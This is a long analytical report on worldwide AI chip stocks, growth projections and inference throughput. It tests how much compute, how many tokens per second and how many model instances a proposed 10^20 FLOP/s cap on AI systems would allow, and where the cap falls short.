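The method for AMD is similar. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so the researchers estimate Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue and work out a price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. They rely mainly on a figure from Amazon for its Trainium2 chips and on outside analysts for Huawei's chips.

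The largest part of the total can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, the model's total for these chips is about 7% below his.

The other estimates are less certain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that new assumptions in January 2026 raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, or about 0.8 million H100-equivalents. In March, the estimate for Trainium2 fell from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million because of Amazon's disclosure, a reduction of about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. The two revisions almost canceled out, but each was about 15 times the cap at 8-bit precision. Most individual estimates have 90% intervals that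 extend about 1.5-fold in either direction.

### What the total overstates and leaves out

The total includes chips that have left the factory but are not yet running. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the typical delay was three months, and 12 million if it was six. Of the 47 million sold by December 2026, about 37 million would be running with a three-month delay and 30 million with a six-month delay.

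Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters much less. The chips it counts from 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so subtracting all of them would lower the current total by about 3%.

Other omissions make the total too low. It leaves out chips from smaller designers, Nvidia's chips from before 2022, and the early chips of several other companies. It also excludes gaming GPUs, which some people use for AI, and the chips in self-driving cars. Gaming GPUs are scattered among millions of owners, so they would be hard to assemble into a system near the cap, but the total in H100-equivalents still doesn't cover all the hardware that can run a neural network.

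### The estimate for December 2026

Published totals have risen quickly, partly because they cover different dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million, and Epoch AI published a figure of around 20 million in May.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the computing power of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI's data put the total at 12 to 12.6 million in mid-2025, which implies 31 to 33 million in mid-2026.

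The other calculation uses quarterly sales, which Epoch AI finds have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. Companies bought about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that growth rate, they would have bought 5 million in the next quarter and 6.3 million in the one after, bringing the cumulative total to about 31 million by mid-2026. The two results are close, though both depend on the same sales data.

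If sales keep growing 26% a quarter, they would reach about 8 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter and 10 million in the fourth, bringing the installed total to about 47 million by early December. Epoch AI's estimate of Broadcom's third-quarter TPU shipments, 2 million H100-equivalents, is consistent with this projection. It would be a quarter of projected third-quarter sales, about the same as the share of the world's AI compute that Google owned at the end of 2025.

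### Who holds the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most because of its TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 46 times the cap at 8-bit precision.

This concentration would help a regulator, since inspecting five companies would cover most of the hardware. But the remaining 29% was still about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough to reach the cap 115 times over in 8-bit or 57 times in 16-bit.

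AI compute is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Aguirre's plan requires at least these two countries, which together have about 82% of the compute, to decide against building superintelligence and then bring others into an agreement. A 10% share of the 2025 total would give China about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 40 times the cap in 8-bit, so an American limit alone would leave more than enough compute elsewhere to exceed the cap.

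Much of the world's AI hardware is used outside the race that worries Aguirre. The five largest American AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the chips in operation if installation took one quarter, or about half if it took two quarters. Epoch AI suggests that the rest served smaller developers, open-weight models, image and audio generation, biology, robotics, and social media recommendations. Some of these uses could still come under the cap, because it applies to an AI system's speed regardless of its purpose.

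### A cap per system does not limit the total

Neither of Aguirre's caps limits how many systems may run at once. With the chips sold by the end of 2025, operators could have run about 400 separate systems at the cap in 8-bit, or 200 in 16-bit. With 47 million H100-equivalents, they could run about 930 in 8-bit, or 470 in 16-bit.

These figures assume that the cap applies to peak rates. If it applies to achieved rates, a system running at 12% utilization, the figure implied for OpenAI's service in 2025, would need about 420,000 H100-equivalents to reach the cap at 8-bit precision. Today's chips could support about 110 such systems.

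Aguirre may find the lack of a total limit acceptable, because hundreds of separate systems don't add up to one runaway system unless they work together. But keeping them separate is difficult. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had 34 times the capped capacity at 8-bit precision. Suppose the company had divided it among 34 research systems working on parts of the same problem, with employees reading each system's results and rewriting the instructions for the others. Every system could comply with the cap, because under Aguirre's definition the causal graph ends where a person significantly changes the input.

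The employees would slow the exchange down, which is much of what a speed limit is for. But they would also have a strong incentive to change as little as possible, and a regulator would have to judge how much editing counts as significant.

### How the cap's share changes

The installed total is the sum of the chips bought in every quarter so far, so it grows even if quarterly sales stay flat. Its growth rate is therefore different from the growth rate of sales.

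Sources sometimes confuse growth in total computing capacity with growth in sales. Epoch AI reported early in 2026 that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Stanford HAI repeated the figure, but Epoch AI had fitted that trend to quarterly sales. The trend also included 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold. The 2.5-fold growth in sales since 2024 is closer to Epoch AI's older estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips alone had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

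When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, total installed compute ends up growing at the same rate. This seems to be happening now, as the total about tripled during 2025 but grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, approaching the 2.5-fold growth in sales.

The table uses 2.6-fold annual growth for the projection to 2028. The last two columns show how many systems could run at the cap if every chip were available and the cap applied to peak rates.

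| Date | Chips sold, millions of H100e | Cap's share, 8-bit | Cap's share, 16-bit | Systems at the cap, 8-bit | Systems at the cap, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 9.6 | 0.53% | 1.05% | 190 | 95 |
| End of 2025 | 20 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 400 | 200 |
| Mid-2026 | 32 | 0.16% | 0.32% | 630 | 320 |
| December 2026 (extrapolated) | 47 | 0.11% | 0.21% | 930 | 470 |
| December 2028 (if growth holds) | 320 | 0.016% | 0.03% | 6,300 | 3,100 |

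When Aguirre published the proposal, a system at the cap would have needed about 1% of the world's AI compute, measured at 16-bit precision. The share is now about 0.2%, and if the trend continues, it would fall to about 0.03% by the end of 2028.

The 2028 figure for 16-bit is probably too low, because Nvidia's Rubin chips are much faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter, so these chips hardly affect the earlier rows. If every chip sold from now on had Rubin's ratio of 16-bit to 8-bit speed, the cap's share in 2028 would be about 0.06%.

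Growth may also slow. Epoch AI sees some signs of this in the sales data, but they are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Money is a more serious constraint. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or 3% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* noted in June that capital spending at the five companies that own most of the chips was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

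The cap's share would keep falling even if sales stopped growing. If companies bought 10 million H100-equivalents every quarter for the next two years, the total would reach about 127 million. The cap would then be 0.04% of the world's 8-bit capacity, less than half its present share.

### Better chips and an adjustable limit

The cap's share of the world's compute falls because companies buy more chips and newer chips are faster. Faster chips also affect how many operators the cap reaches. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that as hardware gets faster, the limits will apply to "smaller and smaller clusters (or even individual GPUs)", and that they will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

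From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, the peak 8-bit rate per chip grew about 1.7-fold a year. If that growth continued, one chip would reach the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s in about 16 years, and a rack of 72 chips in about eight. In 16-bit, where progress has been slower, a single chip would take about 29 years. A cluster above a lower threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission to run, and one chip would reach that threshold in about seven years in 8-bit, or 16 years in 16-bit.

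Falling prices will let more buyers afford enough computing power to reach the cap before then. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, GB300s provided 2.3 times as much computing performance per dollar as H100s. Google's TPU v6e provided 5.9 times as much as H100s, but that estimate uses the price Google pays its supplier, which other companies can't get.

Aguirre answers that the number can be adjusted, but a regulator would first have to decide what to hold constant. The regulator would now have to raise the cap almost fivefold, to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, to keep it at the same share of the world's compute as in March 2025. It would have to lower the cap to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s to keep the same capability out of reach, assuming algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, the rate Aguirre cites.

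The lower number better fits Aguirre's purpose, since a runaway depends on what a system can do rather than on its share of the world's chips. At 8-bit precision, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s is about 1,140 Rubin chips, or 16 racks. Far more operators could afford that than the 50,500 H100s needed to reach the original cap, so each time the regulator lowered the limit, it would have many more sites to inspect.

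## How many tokens per second the cap permits

The cap would also limit how much text an AI system can read and write each second. The simplest estimate counts only arithmetic. The earlier example of a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token:

10^20 / (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^8, or 500 million tokens per second

That is the length of about 3,800 novels every second. The estimate assumes that every operation is useful and that the model has almost no earlier text to take into account, neither of which is true of a real service.

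### Operations per token

Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, adds to the work a model does with its weights. Epoch AI combines the two as follows:

FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters + 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

The context length is the number of earlier tokens. Each layer of a model does attention in many parallel units, called heads. Each head compares the new token with a list of d_k numbers for every earlier token, then combines lists of d_v numbers.

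Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model in Epoch AI's calculations, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Each active parameter takes two operations per token, so the weights take 64 billion. Each of the model's 61 layers has 64 attention heads that work with lists of 128 numbers, so attention adds about 2 million operations for every token of context.

Writing a token takes more computation than reading one. Kimi stores its context in compressed form, and when it writes, it computes attention directly on the compressed version. This takes roughly four times as many attention operations but greatly reduces memory traffic.

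| Tokens of context | FLOP to read one token | FLOP to write one token | Tokens written per second at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66 billion | 72 billion | 1.4 billion |
| 8,000 | 80 billion | 128 billion | 780 million |
| 128,000 | 320 billion | 1.09 trillion | 92 million |

A service must also read the user's input before it writes anything. Suppose a request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The average input token has only 4,000 tokens before it, so:

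- Reading: 8,000 × 72 billion = 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP
- Writing: 1,000 × 132 billion = 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP
- Requests per second at the cap: 10^20 / (7.1 × 10^14) = 140,000

That makes 140 million output tokens per second, with four-fifths of the arithmetic going to processing the input. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same calculation gives only 3.9 million. Both figures assume the cap counts operations actually performed. If it counts the chips' peak rate, the number of tokens depends on how much of that rate the chips can use.

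### Prefill and decode

During prefill, the model processes the input, thousands of tokens at once. Each weight that the chip fetches from memory is used for many tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. During decode, the model generates the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the previous one. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the weights again, along with the stored context, known as the KV cache.

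By a rough calculation, a GB200 chip that used each fetched weight for only one token would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. The chip can fetch 8 terabytes per second from memory, which is 16 trillion 4-bit weights at half a byte each. It does two operations with each weight per token, so it would perform 32 trillion operations per second, compared with a peak 4-bit rate of 10,000 trillion.

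Operators solve this by batching many users' requests. On the GB200, each weight would have to be used for about 300 tokens per fetch to keep the arithmetic units busy. A model like Kimi needs an even larger batch, because each token uses only about 3% of the model's weights and different users' tokens use different ones.

Batching doesn't help with the stored context, since every user has their own. Long conversations are therefore still slow to decode, no matter how many users share the chips.

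### Epoch AI's model of a GB200 rack

In May 2026, Epoch AI used these principles to estimate how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce. The calculation starts with one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6. The rack can do 720 PFLOP/s in 4-bit and move 576 terabytes per second, and the model's weights take up 500 gigabytes.

Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of its two jobs, arithmetic or data movement. For a batch of B users, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the times in milliseconds are:

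| Stage | Arithmetic | Data movement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, all 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 milliseconds are the time needed to fetch all the weights 1,000 times, and everyone in the batch shares that cost. (Epoch AI first derives 0.3 for decode arithmetic but uses 0.5 in its total.)

During prefill, the memory is mostly idle, and during decode the arithmetic units are. With a technique called chunked prefill, the rack reads the next users' input while it writes the current users' output. The whole cycle then takes as long as the larger of the two column totals:

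cycle time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

| Users in the batch | Arithmetic | Data movement | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 |
| 300 | 450 ms | 1,019 ms | 294,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 |

Up to 869 users, a larger batch produces more text in total. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully occupied, and more users only slow everyone down. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches this point at 130 users, because attention takes up much more of the arithmetic.

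Speculative decoding, which uses a draft model, raises output further when data movement is the bottleneck, because the main model fetches its weights once for several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that it triples decode speed for a given batch and multiplies overall throughput by 1.6 to 2. It does not raise output once arithmetic is the bottleneck, but it lets the rack reach its maximum output with fewer users.

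A more detailed version of the model, in which attention can't fully overlap with other work, gives between 610,000 and 640,000 tokens per second. The 111 benchmark runs mentioned earlier led Epoch AI to add three corrections:

- 65% compute efficiency
- 30% bandwidth efficiency, which includes time spent moving data between chips
- 5 milliseconds of delay for each token

The result was 400,000 output tokens per second per rack. With short inputs, the rack is mostly limited by arithmetic, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the first correction.

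### Output at the cap

Multiplying the throughput per rack by the number of racks at the cap gives 56 million output tokens per second if the cap counts 4-bit operations, and four times as many if it counts 16-bit operations. Longer inputs reduce these rates. Epoch AI's total for all Blackwell chips falls from 20 billion tokens per second to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, and to 500 million with 128,000. The table applies the same proportional reductions to the GB200.

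| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Per rack | At the cap, 4-bit (139 racks) | At the cap, 8-bit (278 racks) | At the cap, 16-bit (556 racks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 400,000 | 56 million | 111 million | 222 million |
| 25,000 | 120,000 | 17 million | 33 million | 67 million |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | 1.4 million | 2.8 million | 5.6 million |

With short inputs, the 16-bit figure is higher than the 140 million tokens per second that 10^20 operations could produce. The model runs mostly in 4-bit whichever precision the regulator counts, and the chips are four times as fast in 4-bit. A cluster of 556 racks, which is exactly at the cap by its 16-bit peak, could therefore perform about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second.

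The largest commercial models would produce fewer tokens per second. Epoch AI places Kimi K2.6 close in capability to GPT-5, from August 2025, and guesses from its price that it is much smaller than GPT-5.5. Total size affects how much memory a model needs. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

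#### Measured throughput

Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 tokens per second is probably optimistic for a service that also has to be fast. Its researchers note that the largest Kimi experiments in their data used far fewer chips than a full rack. They required at least 35 tokens per second for each user, about the speed of several commercial services.

Measured rates for another model on the same hardware were much lower. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports May 2026 tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters. The reported rates count input and output tokens together, and there were eight input tokens for every output token, so only a ninth of the total is output. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* adds a June result for the similar B200.

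| Test | Tokens per second for each user | Output tokens per second per chip | At the cap, 4-bit | At the cap, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, no speculative decoding | 15 | 990 | 9.9 million | 40 million |
| GB200, no speculative decoding | 36 | 150 | 1.5 million | 6.1 million |
| B200, with speculative decoding | 75 | 255 | 2.8 million | 11 million |
| Epoch AI's model (Kimi K2.6, GB200) | at least 35 | 5,600 | 56 million | 222 million |

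At similar speeds per user, Epoch AI's estimate is 36 times the measured rate. DeepSeek's larger number of active parameters explains a factor of about 1.5, and speculative decoding might explain another factor of 2, which leaves a factor of about 12. Immature software may explain part of the remaining gap, since DeepSeek's model was new in May. The June result, which used speculative decoding, is higher than the May result even though each user received text twice as fast.

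The chips also ran far below their peak rate. Excluding attention, the GB200s performed about 9% of their peak 4-bit operations at 15 tokens per second per user, and little more than 1% at 36 tokens per second. A cluster whose peak rate equals the cap could therefore be performing anywhere from 10^18 to 4 × 10^19 operations per second, depending on the software and how fast users want their answers.

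The wait for the first word matters too. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a November test of Nvidia's Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user, but a tenth of users waited more than nine seconds for an answer to begin. With five requests at once, it generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user, and a tenth of users waited more than 0.2 seconds.

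### Agents and reused context

Epoch AI's long-context case treats each request as new, so the model has to process all 128,000 tokens. AI agents seldom work that way. An agent that writes software calls the model after each step and sends nearly the same text, with a little added at the end. If the operator has stored the earlier context, the model only has to process the new part.

Quilici and Ibarra's team recorded their company's use of a coding agent and replayed it on different chips. In the DeepSeek tests, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. More than 95% of the input could come from stored context.

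Reuse on this scale changes how much text 10^20 operations per second can produce. For Kimi with 128,000 tokens of input, of which 95% is already stored:

- Reading the 6,400 new tokens: 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP
- Writing 1,000 tokens: 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP
- Output at the cap: about 32 million tokens per second, compared with 3.9 million without reuse

Memory bandwidth would then become the bottleneck. At this length, each user's stored context takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and the rack has to read all of it from memory for every token it generates for that user. At 30% bandwidth efficiency, a GB200 rack could generate about 38,000 tokens per second, and the 139 racks permitted by the cap at 4-bit precision could generate about 5.3 million. Speculative decoding might triple that, reaching half of what the racks' computing capacity would allow.

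The storage system can matter as much as the chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA and Nebius in which eight B300 chips served 512 coding sessions for eight hours. When the operators added shared solid-state storage for old context, the chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens. Without it, 60% of their prefill work was recomputing context they had processed earlier in the session. A regulator that measured FLOP per second would have seen no difference between the two setups.

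### Comparison with real traffic

Google is probably the largest producer of AI text, mainly because of the summaries in its search results. By May 2026 it was reporting 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products, almost certainly counting both input and output. Epoch AI also cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter worldwide, or about 5 billion per second, from the research firm Exponential View.

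Comparing these totals with the cap requires counting input tokens too. With eight input tokens for each output token, Epoch AI's estimate of 56 million output tokens per second becomes about 500 million input and output tokens per second. In 16-bit, it becomes 2 billion.

| Traffic, input and output | Tokens per second | Compared with the 4-bit cap | Compared with the 16-bit cap |
|---|---|---|---|
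| OpenAI, October 2025 (estimate) | 230 million | 0.5 times | 0.1 times |
| Google, May 2026 | 1.2 billion | 2.4 times | 0.6 times |
| World, early 2026 (estimate) | 5 billion | 10 times | 2.5 times |

A single cluster at the 16-bit cap could therefore have handled all of Google's traffic with a trillion-parameter model, if its throughput matched Epoch AI's estimate. At the throughput SemiAnalysis measured when each user received 15 tokens per second, the cluster could have handled less than a third of that traffic.

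Google doesn't disclose which models produce its tokens, and many probably come from small ones. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports that AI Mode, its conversational search, has more than a billion monthly users, and search queries are usually short. If the cap counted the operations of all Google's models together, the traffic reported in May would have reached it with an average of about 42 billion active parameters, ignoring attention. The world's traffic would have reached it with an average of only 10 billion.

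Internal company use is smaller but intensive. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million per second. According to Epoch AI's model, a cluster at the 4-bit cap could serve about 19 times that rate with 25 input tokens for each output token.

All of this traffic is growing. Google (2025) reported 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 and more than 1.3 quadrillion a month in October, which is about 500 million per second. Its traffic then rose to 1.2 billion tokens per second by May, a growth rate of about 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI puts growth in world traffic at about tenfold a year. If both rates have continued, Google now handles about 2.7 billion tokens per second and the world about 17 billion, but no published figures confirm this.

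Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow only 3.4-fold a year, which would make long-context work in particular scarcer and more expensive. That would give operators a strong reason to get more tokens from each chip, and any improvement would also raise the number of tokens the cap permits.

### Chips with the same FLOP per second

Epoch AI has concluded that FLOP per second is a poor measure of how much inference a chip can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

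The index makes newer hardware look far better than its arithmetic speed suggests. According to Nexithon Technologies' account, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for the agent workloads in the index, although its 8-bit rate is only 2.5 times as high. Applied to the cap in 8-bit operations:

- 50,500 H100s: about 2,000 GB300-equivalents of inference capacity
- 20,000 GB300s: 20,000 GB300-equivalents

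Both clusters would be exactly at the cap, but one could do ten times as much work for agents.

The difference probably has more to do with how much memory fast links connect than with how fast the memory is. Faster memory can't explain it, because bandwidth grew by about the same factor as the 8-bit rate. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, and the GB300 has 8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take up about 800 gigabytes in 4-bit. Eight H100s in one server have 640 gigabytes, so the model has to be spread over two servers with much slower connections between them. That leaves 30 gigabytes on each of the 16 chips for users' context. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes on one fast network, which leaves about 275 gigabytes per chip.

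According to the index, B300 processors serve agents only about half as well when connected in groups of eight as in groups of 72. Both arrangements would count the same under the cap unless the regulator also used the network to define a cluster.

SemiAnalysis found a similar effect when it tested two racks. The GB300 has higher 4-bit speed and 50% more memory than the GB200, but the same memory bandwidth. When each user received 27 tokens per second, the GB300 handled 2.83 times as many tokens per chip as the GB200. The extra memory allowed a more efficient way of dividing the work. At slower speeds per user, the advantage shrank to about 20%.

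Old chips also fall behind because programmers stop improving the software for them. Quilici and colleagues give this as one reason chips of the H100's generation run Kimi K3 poorly. An index based on current software therefore partly measures how much work engineers have put into each chip's software.

Li found that, across all chips sold, capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit FLOP/s could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A fixed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would have allowed that much more agent work even if the models had not changed.

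### A limit on memory bandwidth

One possible remedy is a second limit, on how fast a cluster can move data out of memory. For Nvidia's main chips, it would add little. A cluster at the 16-bit cap has about 340 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth with H100s and 320 with GB200s, so a limit of about 320 would allow clusters of almost the same size as the cap does.

The difference would be in specialized machines. The American company Cerebras builds a chip from an entire silicon wafer and keeps the model in memory on the chip itself. youngju.dev (2026) lists 125 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 21 petabytes per second of bandwidth for the WSE-3, the chip in the company's CS-3 computer. The cap would therefore allow 800 of these machines:

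- 800 CS-3s: 16,800 petabytes per second
- 40,000 GB200s: 320 petabytes per second

The Cerebras machines would have more than 50 times the bandwidth at the same FLOP per second. If the listed arithmetic rate includes sparsity, the cap would allow more machines and the difference would be larger.

Memory bandwidth is especially relevant to Aguirre's concern about AI systems that think too fast. A single line of reasoning uses very little arithmetic, and its speed usually depends on how quickly the chips can fetch the model's weights. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* include a test in which eight B200s generated almost 500 tokens per second for one user, with a model that needs 42 gigabytes of weights for each token. The chips used only about a thousandth of their peak 8-bit rate. An operator could make such a system ten times faster and still be far below the cap, whereas a bandwidth limit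 would at least apply to the resource that determines its speed.

Operators can also buy the two kinds of capacity separately. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) reports that the two companies announced a system on December 1 in which GB300s do the prefill and CS-3s do the decode. The companies have published no benchmarks. In such a system, the cap would still limit how much text the agents can read, since prefill needs most of the arithmetic, but it would only weakly limit how fast they write.

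A bandwidth limit would also have gaps. It would not distinguish a GB200 from a GB300, and it would not account for improvements in software. In the test with eight B200s, new software ran the model 3.6 times as fast as in the best conventional result at the same precision. Speculative decoding also produces more tokens each time the model's weights are fetched from memory.

The limit could be too strict for other machines. At 320 petabytes per second, an operator could have only 15 CS-3s. Each has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so together they would hold one copy of Kimi K2.6 and context for a few dozen long conversations.

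A regulator could instead set the limit in units of an index like Epoch AI's, which would include arithmetic, memory and connections. But the chips' relative scores would depend on the model. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 handles up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 80 times as many with Kimi K3. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of about 41. The regulator would have to choose a standard model and workload and replace them as AI systems changed, and each replacement could make a legal cluster illegal even if it had added no chips.

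## How many model instances the cap permits

An instance is one running conversation or agent with its own context. It is not a separate copy of the model. In Epoch AI's calculation, a GB200 rack loads one set of Kimi K2.6's weights and serves thousands of users from it. The number of instances a cluster can run is:

instances = tokens per second at the cap / tokens per second per instance

The formula works only if the chips' memory can hold every instance's context.

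### From tokens to instances

The minimum speed in Epoch AI's throughput model is 35 tokens per second for each user. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 delivered about 30 to 35, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered 50 to 60. With short inputs, a rack produces 400,000 output tokens per second, so:

- Per rack: 400,000 / 35 = about 11,430 instances
- Cap counted in 4-bit operations: 11,430 × 139 racks = 1.6 million
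- Cap counted in 16-bit operations: 11,430 × 556 racks = 6.4 million

The 16-bit count is higher because it allows four times as many racks.

| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Instances per rack | At the cap, 4-bit | At the cap, 8-bit | At the cap, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 11,430 | 1.6 million | 3.2 million | 6.4 million |
| 25,000 | 3,430 | 480,000 | 950,000 | 1.9 million |
| 128,000 | 290 | 40,000 | 79,000 | 160,000 |

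These figures assume that the cap applies to peak rates. If it applies to operations actually performed, 10^20 FLOP/s is enough for about 4 million instances with 8,000 tokens of input, or about 110,000 with 128,000 tokens.

Memory does not limit the number of instances here. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, and Kimi's weights leave 12.9 terabytes free. A short context takes up about 0.3 gigabytes, so 43,000 would fit, almost four times as many as the rack can serve. A 128,000-token context takes up 4.5 gigabytes, so 2,900 would fit, ten times as many as the rack can serve.

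The spare memory is useful for holding the contexts of paused agents. An agent waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply does no arithmetic, but the operator still has to store its context. If long-context agents were active a tenth of the time, a rack could keep about 2,900 sessions open, and the 139 racks at the 4-bit cap could keep about 400,000. A regulator counting instances would have to decide whether to include paused sessions.

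More memory helps, but not dramatically. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares two Nvidia chips, the B200 and the B300, with 384 agent sessions running at once. The B300 has 50% more memory, which increased its throughput, but the two chips performed about equally well for the same total cost of ownership.

The figures in the long-context row are too low for most agents, because they are based on the model reading all 128,000 tokens from scratch. If 95% of the input comes from stored context, a rack could write about 38,000 tokens per second instead of 10,000, and the cap would allow about 150,000 long-context instances in 4-bit and 600,000 in 16-bit.

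### Fewer instances, running faster

An operator can also use the same chips to run fewer instances at higher speed. Epoch AI uses a figure of about 380 words per minute for human thinking, which is roughly 8.4 tokens per second. An instance writing 35 tokens per second is therefore about four times as fast.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted much higher speeds in a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*. He expected that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ten times human speed is 84 tokens per second. Assuming, optimistically, that the racks kept their full short-context throughput at that speed, the cap would allow 660,000 instances of Kimi in 4-bit and 2.6 million in 16-bit. At 100 times human speed, it would allow 66,000 to 260,000.

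Real chips lose much of their total throughput when they answer each user faster. The eight B200s that wrote almost 500 tokens per second in the test served only one user. A cluster at the 4-bit cap would have about 11,100 B200s, enough to run 1,400 instances at that speed. A cluster at the 16-bit cap could run 5,600. Each instance would write about 60 times as fast as a person thinks. Operators would have to trade the number of instances against their speed, but the cap doesn't limit either one alone.

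### Agents measured on real hardware

The estimates for Kimi come from a theoretical model adjusted to fit benchmarks of single requests. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models and hardware, launched a newer benchmark that counts agents directly. According to its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the test replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software projects.

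A session can have up to 200 turns. Each request has about 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens, with an average of 27,000. The test allows techniques that commercial services use, including stored context and speculative decoding, and checks that they don't reduce accuracy. It also simulates the time agents spend waiting for other software, with a median delay of one second.

The system has to meet two targets at once. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the first model tested, the easiest tier requires:

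- at least 20 tokens per second on three-quarters of requests;
- a wait of no more than 10 seconds for the first token on 95% of requests.

The harder tiers require 60 tokens per second with a wait of at most 5 seconds, and 180 tokens per second with a wait of at most 3 seconds. The testers double the number of agents until the system misses a target, then search between the last success and the first failure for the highest number it can sustain.

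NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip at 30 tokens per second. (NVIDIA's account lists tiers of 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second, which differ from those of Artificial Analysis.) Multiplying by the number of chips at the cap gives:

- 4-bit: 57.5 × 6,670 = 380,000 agents
- 8-bit: 57.5 × 20,000 = 1.15 million
- 16-bit: 57.5 × 40,000 = 2.3 million

At a lower target of 20 tokens per second, Forkast gives 91,507 agents per megawatt, compared with NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 at 30 tokens per second. If each chip draws the same power at both speeds, the counts under the cap rise by half, to between 570,000 and 3.4 million.

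In this benchmark, Artificial Analysis counts only the power that the accelerators draw, not the power for ordinary processors, networking and cooling. NVIDIA's two figures work out to about 0.94 kilowatts per GB300, while a whole site needs about 1.9 kilowatts for each. A megawatt of site power would therefore run about 30,000 agents, half the benchmark's figure.

The result is close to the estimate of 480,000 instances for Kimi in 4-bit with 25,000 tokens of input. The agreement is partly luck, because the benchmark's agents pause and reuse context, which raises the number of instances the cap permits, while DeepSeek's model has 50% more active parameters than Kimi, which lowers it.

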